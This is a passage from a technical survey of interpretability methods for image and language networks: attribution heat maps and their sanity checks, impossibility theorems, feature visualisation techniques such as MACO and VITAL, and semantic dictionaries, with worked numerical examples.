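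A handful of explanations isn't enough to detect a spurious feature reliably. If a fifth of horse photographs carry the tag, someone who reads five heat maps at random has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no tagged photograph. Reading fourteen would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also notes that some explanations look valid even when a model relies on a spurious feature, because not every input contains it. The study illustrates SpRAy on handwritten digits, with half of the zeros coloured red.

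Grouping heat maps can miss small groups and patterns that change position. Lapuschkin and colleagues link each map to about log *n* others, where *n* is the number of images. For 50 airplanes that is about four, but each of the three seaplanes has only two others like it, so each would also be linked to ordinary airplanes and the three would not form a separate group. The method also compares heat maps position by position, so two horses in different parts of the picture can produce very different maps even if the model recognised them in the same way. This probably makes it best at finding artefacts in fixed places, such as a tag near the bottom or padding at the edges.

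Researchers have adapted the method to medical images. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) first warps heat maps of brain scans to a standard brain, so that each position refers to the same anatomy in every patient. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) uses SpRAy to study the routine step of removing the skull from scans, and concludes that this step leads classifiers to learn shortcuts. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) also groups images by the credit that each hidden neuron receives, which brings the method closer to neuron statistics. The paper stresses that a person still has to decide whether an unusual group reflects a valid or a spurious strategy.

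Szeliga's claim is therefore wrong about computing the explanations and only partly right about using them. People cannot read thousands of heat maps, but they can read a few groups, though they may miss the rarest cases.

### Whether a heat map depends on the network

All of this assumes that the heat maps reflect what the network computes. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 with two experiments. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the heat maps changed. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images, and compared its heat maps with those of a normally trained network. A heat map that stays the same in these tests can't reflect what the network learned.

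Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training.

With random weights in several parts of the network, the heat maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird, although the pattern of positive and negative credit no longer matched the original. The outline probably remained because both methods multiply by the pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero and get no credit, so the digit's shape appears in the map whatever the network's weights are.

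Two replies qualified these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. The researchers made pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. This shows that the method can respond to what a network has learned, though not that it does so on ordinary photographs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) is closer to the original result. In its tests, every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

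The weight test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds that the heat maps change a great deal, and takes this as a sign that they show what the model sees. But passing the test is weak evidence that a method is right, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also produce different maps for different weights. Failing the test is still a good reason to reject a method.

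### Whether credit predicts behaviour

People often read a positive share as meaning that more of a feature would raise the score, and a share of zero as meaning that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither conclusion follows for a large family of methods, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods are *complete*, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for the baseline:

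$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the share of feature $j$, and $X$ is drawn from the baseline. The methods are also *linear*, meaning that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function.

For example, suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 1. In model A, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1. In model B, the output rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls steadily to 1. Completeness requires the feature's share to be 1 in both models, because both outputs end up 1 above their baseline value. But raising the feature slightly above 1 would increase model A's output and reduce model B's, if both continue in the same direction. The gradients at the feature's value, 1 for model A and −2 for model B, show this difference.

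The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers any test that uses only a feature's share to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. In the worst case, the test's rates of correct answers for the two kinds add up to at most 1, which random guessing also achieves. The theorem applies to model classes rich enough to contain such awkward pairs, which neural networks generally are.

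A worst case might never occur in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of three image datasets, including CIFAR-10. For 20 test images and a sample of ten pixels, they changed each pixel by up to 10% of its range to see whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and plain gradients predicted the answers about as well as guessing. On tables of data, such as measurements of wine, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better.

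The image experiments are weaker evidence against heat maps than they seem. Few people use a heat map to predict the effect of slightly changing a single pixel, and the experiments don't test whether a heat map can locate something as large as a copyright tag. However, the theorem also applies to groups of features, so a bright region doesn't guarantee that changing it would affect the output.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on ranking features that tend to occur together. Suppose floats and water appear in the same photographs, and of two equally accurate networks, one relies on floats and the other on water. A ranking that is faithful to each network will change when someone retrains it, while a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of them. The only other option is to leave the two features unranked. The proof is short, and the paper includes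 a computer-checked version. The result matters most for general claims about which features count, and less for explaining a decision that one particular network has already made.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model many times. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell, with over 90% reliability, whether a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%. The test assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, but it requires only the model's outputs. Lapuschkin and colleagues could test the copyright tag with a few edited photographs, because the heat maps had already narrowed the search to one corner.

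## Drawing the input that excites a neuron most

Feature visualisation constructs an input, whereas neuron statistics and attribution both start from photographs a researcher already has. For the invented float detector, which responded to three of 500 photographs, feature visualisation might produce a picture of floats without anyone having to find those three.

### From noise to a picture

Researchers still largely follow the procedure in *Feature Visualization*. It starts with an *objective*, the number to maximise. This can be a neuron's activation at one position, a whole channel's activation or the score for a class.

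Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures of a class, such as "dog", by maximising the network's raw score for it than by maximising the probability the network assigns to it. The easiest way to raise that probability is often to remove evidence for the other classes, which doesn't require a dog. They aren't sure this explains the difference, because the probability may simply be harder to optimise.

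The algorithm begins with an image of random noise, $x_0$, and changes it repeatedly:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x_t)$$

Here $a$ is the objective, $\nabla_x a$ is its gradient with respect to every pixel value, and $\eta$ sets the step size. If the gradient for one pixel's red value is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.1, that red value rises by 0.05. The process is like training, except that it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps per picture using Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each value.

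Without further constraints, the result is mostly noise that activates the neuron strongly. For example, suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a gradient of 0.02 or −0.02, in no visible pattern. Changing every value by 0.1 in the direction of its gradient raises the activation by about 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 6.1. A dog raised the dog detector's activation by as much in earlier examples, but a person would see this change only as faint speckle.

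Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why the noise has such a fine grain, but suspect that pooling and convolutions that skip positions are partly responsible. For example, a detector that is three pixels wide and moves two at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall in two patches and pixels 4 and 6 in only one, so if the weights are equal, pixels 3 and 5 get twice the gradient. Repeated over a whole image, this creates a checkerboard pattern.

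### Three families of constraint

To get a recognisable picture, researchers restrict the search. A common way is to subtract a penalty $R$ for unnatural images, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets its strength:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

*Frequency penalties* discourage fine detail. One example is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect.

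*Transformation robustness* favours images that still activate the neuron after a small change. At each step, the algorithm shifts, rotates or resizes the image at random before computing the gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted images by up to 16 pixels, resized them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and then shifted them again.

The table shows how both constraints work for two invented neurons that each take a row of six pixels as input. One has weights that alternate between 1 and −1, so it responds most strongly to fine stripes. The other has weights of −1 on the left half and 1 on the right half, so it responds most strongly to an edge. Each row of pixels in the table gives its neuron the highest possible activation if pixel values range from 0 to 1.

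| Pixels | Total variation | Activation | Activation after a one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Both constraints suppress the stripes more than the edge. But the edge still incurs a penalty, unlike a plain grey row, so a strong frequency penalty also removes real edges. A filter that smooths flat areas but preserves edges reduces this problem. If a neuron does detect fine stripes, both constraints will hide that.

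*Learned priors* use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. For instance, the algorithm can limit its search to images that a generator network can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the second model. If a neuron responds only to floppy ears, a generator trained on photographs will probably add a head, a body and a lawn.

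Weak constraints produce images unlike anything the network would receive in use, but strong ones may produce images that reflect the constraint instead of what the neuron detects. Picking photographs from a dataset is the strongest constraint, since it allows only images that already exist.

### Updating the method for larger networks

*Feature Visualization* also has the algorithm adjust the strengths of the waves that add up to the image (its Fourier representation), rather than the pixels directly. It scales the waves so that coarse and fine ones have equal energy, and separates the colours in a similar way. This makes fine noise slower to form.

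In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that the remedy stops working in larger modern networks. They drew all 1,000 ImageNet classes for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and found that the pictures had far more energy in fine waves than photographs do. Adding more random transformations did not help. They did not see this problem in older networks such as VGG.

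Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase. Fel and colleagues therefore fix every magnitude at its average over real photographs and let the algorithm change only the phases. Their method, MACO, cannot build up extra energy in fine waves and needs only two random changes, cropping and added noise. It takes very little from photographs, since it uses the same average magnitudes for every picture. An object in the picture is therefore less likely to come from the constraint than it would be with a generator.

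Recent papers still use both MACO and the older constraints. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to draw a single picture for the whole set of neurons that contributed to a prediction. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations to draw the features of a sparse autoencoder rather than single neurons.

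### Getting several pictures from one neuron

A single optimised picture can mislead even if it is free of noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give the example of unit 143 in the GoogLeNet layer mixed4a, whose picture contains eyes and downward curves, so the neuron looks like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. Other pictures that activated the neuron had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, broadly confirmed this.

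They obtained these extra pictures by optimising several images at once, with a *diversity term* that rewards differences between them. For each image, the algorithm calculates how strongly every pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{\text{positions}} a_i\,a_j$$

The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the images' tables of $G$ values. Cosine similarity is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and 0 when they are orthogonal.

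Suppose a layer has a fur channel and a wheel channel. Pictures A and B both activate the fur channel at 2, A on the left and B on the right, while picture C activates the wheel channel at 2. For A and B, the only nonzero value is fur with fur, which is 4, so their similarity is 1. For C, the only nonzero value is wheel with wheel, so its similarity to A is 0. Moving the fur to the other side of the picture is therefore not rewarded, but replacing it with a wheel is.

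When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added the diversity term, the algorithm produced images of cats, foxes and cars for unit 55 of mixed4e, which showed that the neuron responds to all three.

But the term makes the pictures differ whether or not the neuron has several meanings, which can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes. It can also divide a concept in unnatural ways. For example, one neuron responds to many kinds of ball. A person would want separate pictures of a football and a golf ball, but nothing in the algorithm favours that division. Different pictures are a good reason to suspect that a neuron responds to several things, and testing it on photographs can then settle whether it responds to each one.

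### Drawings and real photographs

Collecting the photographs that activate a neuron most is not a full substitute for drawing its input, even if photographs are needed anyway, because some things often appear together in photographs. As an earlier section described, almost all the training photographs of tench show a person holding the fish. The top photographs for a neuron in such a network would probably contain both fish and hands, whichever of them the neuron detects. Optimisation can separate the two because the objective rewards adding hands only if they raise the activation.

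Researchers can also use optimisation to study cases for which no photograph exists. For example, they can maximise the activation of two neurons together, or find out how a picture would have to change for a second neuron to respond.

Photographs show the whole range of a neuron's responses. Suppose cats activate a neuron at 6, foxes at 4 and cars at 2. Optimisation would produce an image of a cat, or of something that activates the neuron even more strongly, while photographs sorted by activation would show foxes and cars further down the list. Photographs also show how often each occurs, which a drawing cannot.

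### Whether the network treats the picture like a photograph

Even if a picture looks like a cat to a person, the network may process it differently from a photograph of a cat. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the class outputs of GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), chosen because there is no dispute about what the output for "cat" should respond to.

They drew a picture for each class with the 2017 method, ran it through the network and recorded the activations in every layer. They then measured how similar these were to the activations for photographs of the same class, using Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. For scale, they also compared photographs of the same class with each other and photographs of different classes with each other. If $r$ is the average correlation, the rescaled similarity is

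$$s = \frac{r_{\text{picture}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

For example, if photographs correlate at 0.50 within a class and 0.30 between classes, and the drawn picture correlates at 0.32 with photographs of its class, $s$ is 0.1.

In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, $s$ was close to 0, meaning that a drawing of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of aeroplanes or pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Differences in edges and colours would be unremarkable, but the mismatch extended to layers that researchers describe as detecting parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat ought to activate the same ear and paw detectors as a photograph.

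Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is broader than their test, which covered only the class outputs of one network. Part of the mismatch could arise because photographs of a class often share a type of background that a drawing lacks. The test also provides little evidence about drawings made for neurons in early layers, and such a drawing may correctly show that a neuron prefers fur. But the test is strong evidence against treating a drawing of a class as showing how the network recognises that class.

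Whoever controls a model can alter its visualisations without noticeably changing how it behaves on ordinary images, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on the visualisations alone.

### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on feature visualisation that better pictures would not remove. They assume that the method works perfectly, giving the inputs with the lowest and highest activations along with both values, and ask how well someone could then predict the activation for a new input.

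One safe strategy is always to guess the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than half the range:

$$\left|\,a(x) - \frac{a_{\min}+a_{\max}}{2}\,\right| \;\le\; \frac{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}{2}$$

According to the theorem, no other rule for making predictions from the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error if we know only that the function is a neural network. This is still true if we also know that the function only rises, or that it consists of straight pieces. No rule is guaranteed to tell whether the activation for a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

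Two invented neurons illustrate why. Each neuron's activation depends only on how much of the image is covered in fur, and changes linearly between the values in the table.

| Share covered in fur | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 9.90 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 9.94 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 9.99 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

Feature visualisation would give the same result for neurons A and B, an image full of fur with an activation of 10. But for a typical photograph of a dog, with fur over half the image, A hardly responds and B responds almost fully. Someone who knew only the extremes would have to predict the same activation for both neurons, and would be wrong by at least 4.9 for one of them.

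This can also happen without such sharp bends. Suppose one neuron's activation is 9 × ear + 1 × snout and another's is 1 × ear + 9 × snout, where each feature ranges from 0 to 1. Both neurons have a minimum of 0 with neither feature and a maximum of 10 with both, but for an image with an ear and no snout, their activations are 9 and 1. The guarantee holds only under strong assumptions, such as that the function is constant or is a straight line with a single input.

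A population statistic such as mean activation would distinguish A from B. Over photographs with amounts of fur spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the mean would be 0.55 for A and 9.45 for B. But if no photograph in the sample had more than 90% fur, A's highest activation would be 0.10. A would then look almost dead, and only an optimised image would show how strongly it can respond.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that trained neurons are as awkward as A and B. A few photographs with moderate amounts of fur would be enough to tell these two apart. This fits the advice of Geirhos and colleagues to use feature visualisation to explore rather than to confirm, and always to combine it with other methods, including real images. A drawing full of fur is a good reason to suspect that a neuron detects fur, but testing that suspicion requires photographs with and without fur.

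### Matching real activations instead of maximising

The theorem applies to methods that maximise activation, so one response is to stop maximising. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) look for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real images. To visualise a class, they use random photographs of that class as references. To visualise an inner neuron, they use crops from the photographs that activate it most.

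For each channel, the algorithm sorts the activations in the drawing and in a reference photograph, then compares the two sorted lists. Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 3 and 1 at three positions in the drawing, and 2, 0 and 0.5 in the photograph. Sorted, these are 0, 1, 3 and 0, 0.5, 2. The mean squared difference is (0 + 0.25 + 1)/3, or 0.42, and the algorithm changes the drawing to reduce it. Because position doesn't matter, the drawing need not copy any photograph's layout. A drawing that repeats an eye twenty times would have a large error because it would have too many high activations.

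For inner neurons, matching alone would again mix what the neuron detects with things that often appear alongside it. For example, most of the reference crops for a neuron that detects birds' beaks may also contain grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its relevance to the chosen neuron, using layer-wise relevance propagation, the attribution method that divides credit backwards through the layers. Grass that contributes nothing to the beak neuron then gets no weight.

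The VITAL paper compares its method with the 2017 method, with MACO and with DeepInversion, which draws classes but not inner neurons. To test whether the pictures were recognisable, it used CLIP, a separate model, to classify them. The table gives the percentage that CLIP classified correctly.

| Network | 2017 method | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 29.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
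| DenseNet121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | – | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | – | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | – | 56.0 | 65.8 |

The networks assigned 90 to 100% of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, but only 9 to 66% of MACO's. People also found VITAL's pictures easier to understand. In both networks where it ran, DeepInversion did slightly better than VITAL on a measure of how closely the pictures' features match those of photographs.

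These large improvements in recognisability don't necessarily mean that the pictures show more accurately what the neuron responds to. CLIP named VITAL's pictures for ViT-L-16 more often than it named real photographs, so a high score may mean only that a picture is typical of its class. VITAL is also closer to the dataset end of the range of constraints, and its pictures depend on which references the researcher picks. It would probably do well on the similarity test of Geirhos and colleagues, partly because it is designed to adjust the image until its activations resemble those of photographs.

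The pictures can still suggest useful hypotheses. In one network, the three neurons most relevant to "pineapple" seemed to detect collections of fruit, and many training photographs of pineapples show such collections. Görgün and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. They also report that VITAL, like the other methods, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

Drawing a class takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and drawing an inner neuron takes two to three minutes. At that rate, drawing the 1,536 neurons in Szeliga's network would take 51 to 77 hours on one machine, although a network that small should be quicker.

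### Why text is harder

Bäuerle and Wexler, in *What does BERT dream of?*, say the basic obstacle to feature visualisation in language models is that there is nothing between the words "green" and "red", whereas a pixel can change gradually from one colour to the other. An algorithm can gradually adjust a token's *embedding*, the list of numbers the model converts it into, but the result may be far from the embedding of any real token.

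Bäuerle and Wexler tried to avoid this problem by starting with a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually narrowing it to one. The results were unpredictable, and whole sentences soon turned into gibberish. In one run, the best word for the neuron was "hands", but its weight fell very low early on and couldn't recover. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the tokens with the most similar embeddings, so the algorithm couldn't reach "for" through gradual changes.

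Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, optimised inputs for 924 neurons in BERT without requiring each input to be a real word. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for each neuron's best real word. The optimised inputs resembled no word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit".

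Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words. This conclusion is not very secure, because they optimised their inputs without constraints, and they acknowledge that these inputs may be the equivalent of the noise that unconstrained optimisation produces in images. BERT never receives such inputs in normal use. They got more meaningful results by choosing the 250 neurons that a word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimising an input to excite them together. The word nearest to the resulting input was the original word in 67% of cases.

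Searching among real tokens avoids impossible inputs. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, start with a random string of 12 tokens, use gradients to shortlist replacements, try some of them and keep the best. They maximise

$$f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

where $f$ is the neuron's activation on text $t$ and $H$ is how improbable the language model finds the text, averaged over its tokens. Because the best $\lambda$ differs between neurons, they run eight values side by side, which gives a range from readable text with moderate activation to gibberish with high activation.

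One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "i.e. for example" activated it more strongly, and a search through ordinary text would be unlikely to find these. But 60 optimisation runs from different random starts reached maximum activations ranging from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have missed the pattern. At activations up to 5, the neuron also responded to many things unrelated to examples, which would not have been visible from the strongest inputs alone.

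In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) try to make the search depend less on luck. Their method builds several separate groups of prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then improves them with two kinds of replacement, one guided by gradients and the other by the model's predictions. Keeping the groups separate stops the search from settling too early on variants of one prompt. They tested the method on 486 features that a sparse autoencoder found in Google's Gemma 2 2B, and it reached higher activations than Thompson and colleagues' method on 78.6% of them. The comparison somewhat favours ADAPT because it ignores readability, which the older method also optimises for.

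Cardoso and colleagues also question whether readable text is worth pursuing. Adding a penalty for improbable text to a simpler token-swapping method lowered the activations it reached and did not make its prompts easier for raters to interpret. Prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any example in the dataset were mostly easy to interpret, even when they were not fluent. The test covered only 60 features and used three raters, one of whom was an author.

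For language models, computing time also affects the choice between optimising a prompt and searching real text. Each optimised prompt needs its own run, which took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor in these experiments, while one pass through a large collection of text can find the strongest examples for thousands of neurons at once. Optimisation is therefore faster for a handful of neurons, but searching real text is faster for a survey of a whole model.

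## Building a semantic dictionary

Feature visualisation produces a picture of what activates a neuron, such as a floppy ear, but the picture does not show whether the neuron responded to a particular photograph. A semantic dictionary pairs this picture with the neuron's activation on the photograph.

### Pairing activations with pictures

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, each dictionary covers one position in the photograph and lists a layer's channels from the strongest activation to the weakest. Drawing a picture for every channel is slow, but the researcher does it only once and can reuse the pictures for every photograph. For a Labrador on a lawn, two positions might give these activations (the numbers are invented):

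| Picture | At the ear | On the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 4.0 | 0 |
| Fur | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Dog's snout | 0.8 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 3.2 |

The dictionary for the ear would list floppy ear first, then fur, then snout. For the lawn, it would list grass first. Repeating this at every position gives a grid of what the layer detected and where. Repeating it for several layers shows the detected features changing from edges to parts of objects.

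Sorting by raw activation favours channels that have high activations for almost everything. Suppose the fur channel averages 2.0 over many photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the snout channel averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A fur activation of 2.5 is then one standard deviation above average and a snout activation of 0.8 is five above, yet fur ranks higher. Dividing each activation by its channel's standard deviation would help, but calculating that deviation requires many photographs.

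### From a floppy ear to "Labrador"

To find out which detections led to the label, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues combine the dictionary with gradient times activation, which they apply between hidden layers as well as from a hidden layer to the output. If $a_i$ is the activation of a neuron in one layer and $b_j$ the activation of a neuron in a later layer, the first neuron's share of the second is

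$$s_{i \to j} = a_i\,\frac{\partial b_j}{\partial a_i}$$

Suppose the floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 3.0, and a later neuron that detects dogs' heads has an activation of 2.5. If the gradient of the head detector with respect to the floppy-ear neuron is 0.4, the floppy-ear neuron contributes 1.2 to the head detector. If the gradient of the "Labrador retriever" score with respect to the head detector is 0.6, the head detector contributes 1.5 to the score. A researcher can use these contributions to trace the floppy-ear neuron's influence through the head detector to the label.

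The calculation doesn't need pictures, but without them its result would be a statement like "channel 12 supports channel 340". In the interface that Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues built, clicking on a channel shows the earlier channels that contributed most to it and the later ones that it supports most. A separate view shows which of the 1,000 classes each part of the photograph supports. Adding up the shares by channel removes the information about where the ear was, while the view by position doesn't show which detector responded there.

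Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues consider attribution between neighbouring layers reliable, because one layer is almost a linear function of the layer before it. This is a little too confident. In the earlier example, an ear neuron and a snout neuron fed directly into a neuron with a bias of −3, and gradient times activation gave them a combined credit of 4.0 for an output of 1.0. For layers further apart, Olah and colleagues rely on their experience that credit flows more consistently from high-level features to the output than from the output back to the pixels.

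The heat maps by position also use altered gradients. GoogLeNet's pooling steps pass on only the largest value in each patch, which makes the gradients noisy. The researchers therefore shared each gradient among all the values in the patch and cancelled the remaining checkerboard pattern. This makes the maps easier to read, but they no longer follow the network's gradients exactly. Guided backpropagation also alters gradients, and it failed the test with random weights, so these maps would be worth testing in the same way.

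### Pictures instead of words

Because semantic dictionaries use pictures, natural language doesn't limit them as Szeliga suggests. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different lengths, degrees of droopiness and surroundings, but in words they would all be "floppy ear". Other detectors might respond to something familiar that has no short name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, or to something that people have never needed to distinguish. For a network that processes sound, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues suggest using audio clips instead of pictures.

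Szeliga's criticism applies better to methods that choose a neuron's label from a list of concepts, since the right concept may not be on the list. Pictures still require some language, because anyone who reports a finding has to name what the picture shows, and a reader who sees only the words "floppy ear" misses the picture's detail.

Szeliga also suggests simplifying an optimised picture until people can name what it shows, then using neuron statistics to check that the simplified picture still affects the neuron as the original did. This would be sensible, but it needs many versions of both pictures, because comparing one activation from each would show little about the neuron.

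### Reducing hundreds of channels to a few groups

A layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels produces 100,352 activations for one photograph. Nobody can read a dictionary of that size, and Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues think even hundreds of channels can overwhelm people. But many channels tend to respond together, so a single picture can represent a group of them.

The researchers find these groups by *non-negative matrix factorisation*. They arrange the activations in a matrix $A$, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and look for two smaller matrices whose product is as close to $A$ as possible:

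$$\min_{S \ge 0,\; F \ge 0}\; \|A - SF\|^2$$

Each row of $F$ is a group, given as an amount of each channel. Each column of $S$ gives one group's strength at every position. For example, take four positions (the middle of the ear, its edge, its tip against the lawn, and the lawn) and three channels (floppy ear, fine texture and grass):

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\2&1&0\\2&2&2\\0&2&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

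The first group is two parts floppy ear to one part fine texture, and the second is two parts grass to one part fine texture. The middle of the ear contains only the first group, at a strength of 2, and the tip contains both groups, each at a strength of 1. The texture channel belongs to both groups, which would not be possible if each channel could belong to only one.

If negative numbers were allowed, the groups (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1) would also reproduce the matrix exactly, with strengths of 2 and 2 in the middle of the ear and 2 and −2 on the lawn. But these groups stand for "everything" and "ear minus grass", which are harder to picture. In the experience of Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, non-negative groups represent the activations less efficiently but seem more independent and meaningful.

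Using six groups reduces the layer's 100,352 activations to 6 × (196 + 512) = 4,248 numbers and gives the reader only six pictures to look at, but it loses detail. Suppose a fourth channel detects insects and has an activation of 1 in the middle of the ear and 0 elsewhere. If the two groups otherwise stay the same, the best fit adds a third of a unit of "insect" to the ear group. The reconstruction then has an insect activation of 0.67 in the middle of the ear and 0.33 at both the edge and the tip, where there is no insect.

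The information lost depends on what the researcher factorises. They can factorise activations to preserve what the layer detected, gradients to preserve what would change the output, or attributions to preserve what caused the output. If the insect was irrelevant to the label "Labrador", a factorisation of attributions could drop it harmlessly.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also try to make the groups in one layer fit those in the next. They divide each activation between the later groups in proportion to the absolute size of its attribution to each. For example, an activation of 4 with attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 to two later groups is split into 3 and 1. They are not confident that this is the best way.

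A more serious limitation is that the groups describe only one photograph. A picture of the same dog on a sofa needs a new factorisation, which might group the ear with the upholstery. Since there is no single "ear group" shared across photographs, nobody can count how often it appears in a thousand of them.

Factorising activations from many images together removes this limitation. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) took activations at one random position in each of a million images and looked for directions that explained the variation among them. They tested four algorithms on artificial edge detectors whose responses depended on the spacing, angle and phase of an edge. Independent component analysis recovered all three properties, principal component analysis recovered two, and non-negative matrix factorisation recovered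 none.

This counts against using the 2018 algorithm on whole populations, though the test had a different goal from that of Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues. An edge's angle varies along a scale, whereas an ear group is either present to some degree or absent. Dey and colleagues also judged by eye whether a direction matched a property, and they acknowledge the risk of seeing what one expects.

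### Testing whether a neuron keeps its meaning

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues name two assumptions behind their interfaces. The first is that a neuron has a fairly consistent meaning across images, which its picture shows accurately. The second is that attribution makes sense and its methods can be trusted. They found many neurons in GoogLeNet that seemed to satisfy the first assumption, but they also found polysemantic ones.

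Consistent meaning is a claim about many inputs, so population statistics can test it. A researcher could collect photographs from across the floppy-ear neuron's range of activations and have people mark those that contain a floppy ear. The results might look like this (again invented):

| Activation | Photographs checked | With a floppy ear |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 50 | 48 |
| 2 to 4 | 50 | 30 |
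| 0.5 to 2 | 50 | 10 |

An entry with an activation of 4.5 would then be right about 96% of the time, compared with only 20% for an entry with an activation of 1.0. The dictionary could show this percentage beside each picture. The researcher could also look through the 20 photographs in the middle band that have no floppy ear. If most of them contain leather handbags, the neuron needs a second picture.

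Szeliga suggests using active classes together with semantic dictionaries, but the ten CIFAR-10 labels are too coarse for this test. The number of active classes isn't enough to tell whether a neuron detects only one thing either, since even a pure dog detector can have ten. However, Szeliga's method accepts any set of classes, so someone with labels for ears, wheels and other parts could use it to look for unexpected responses.

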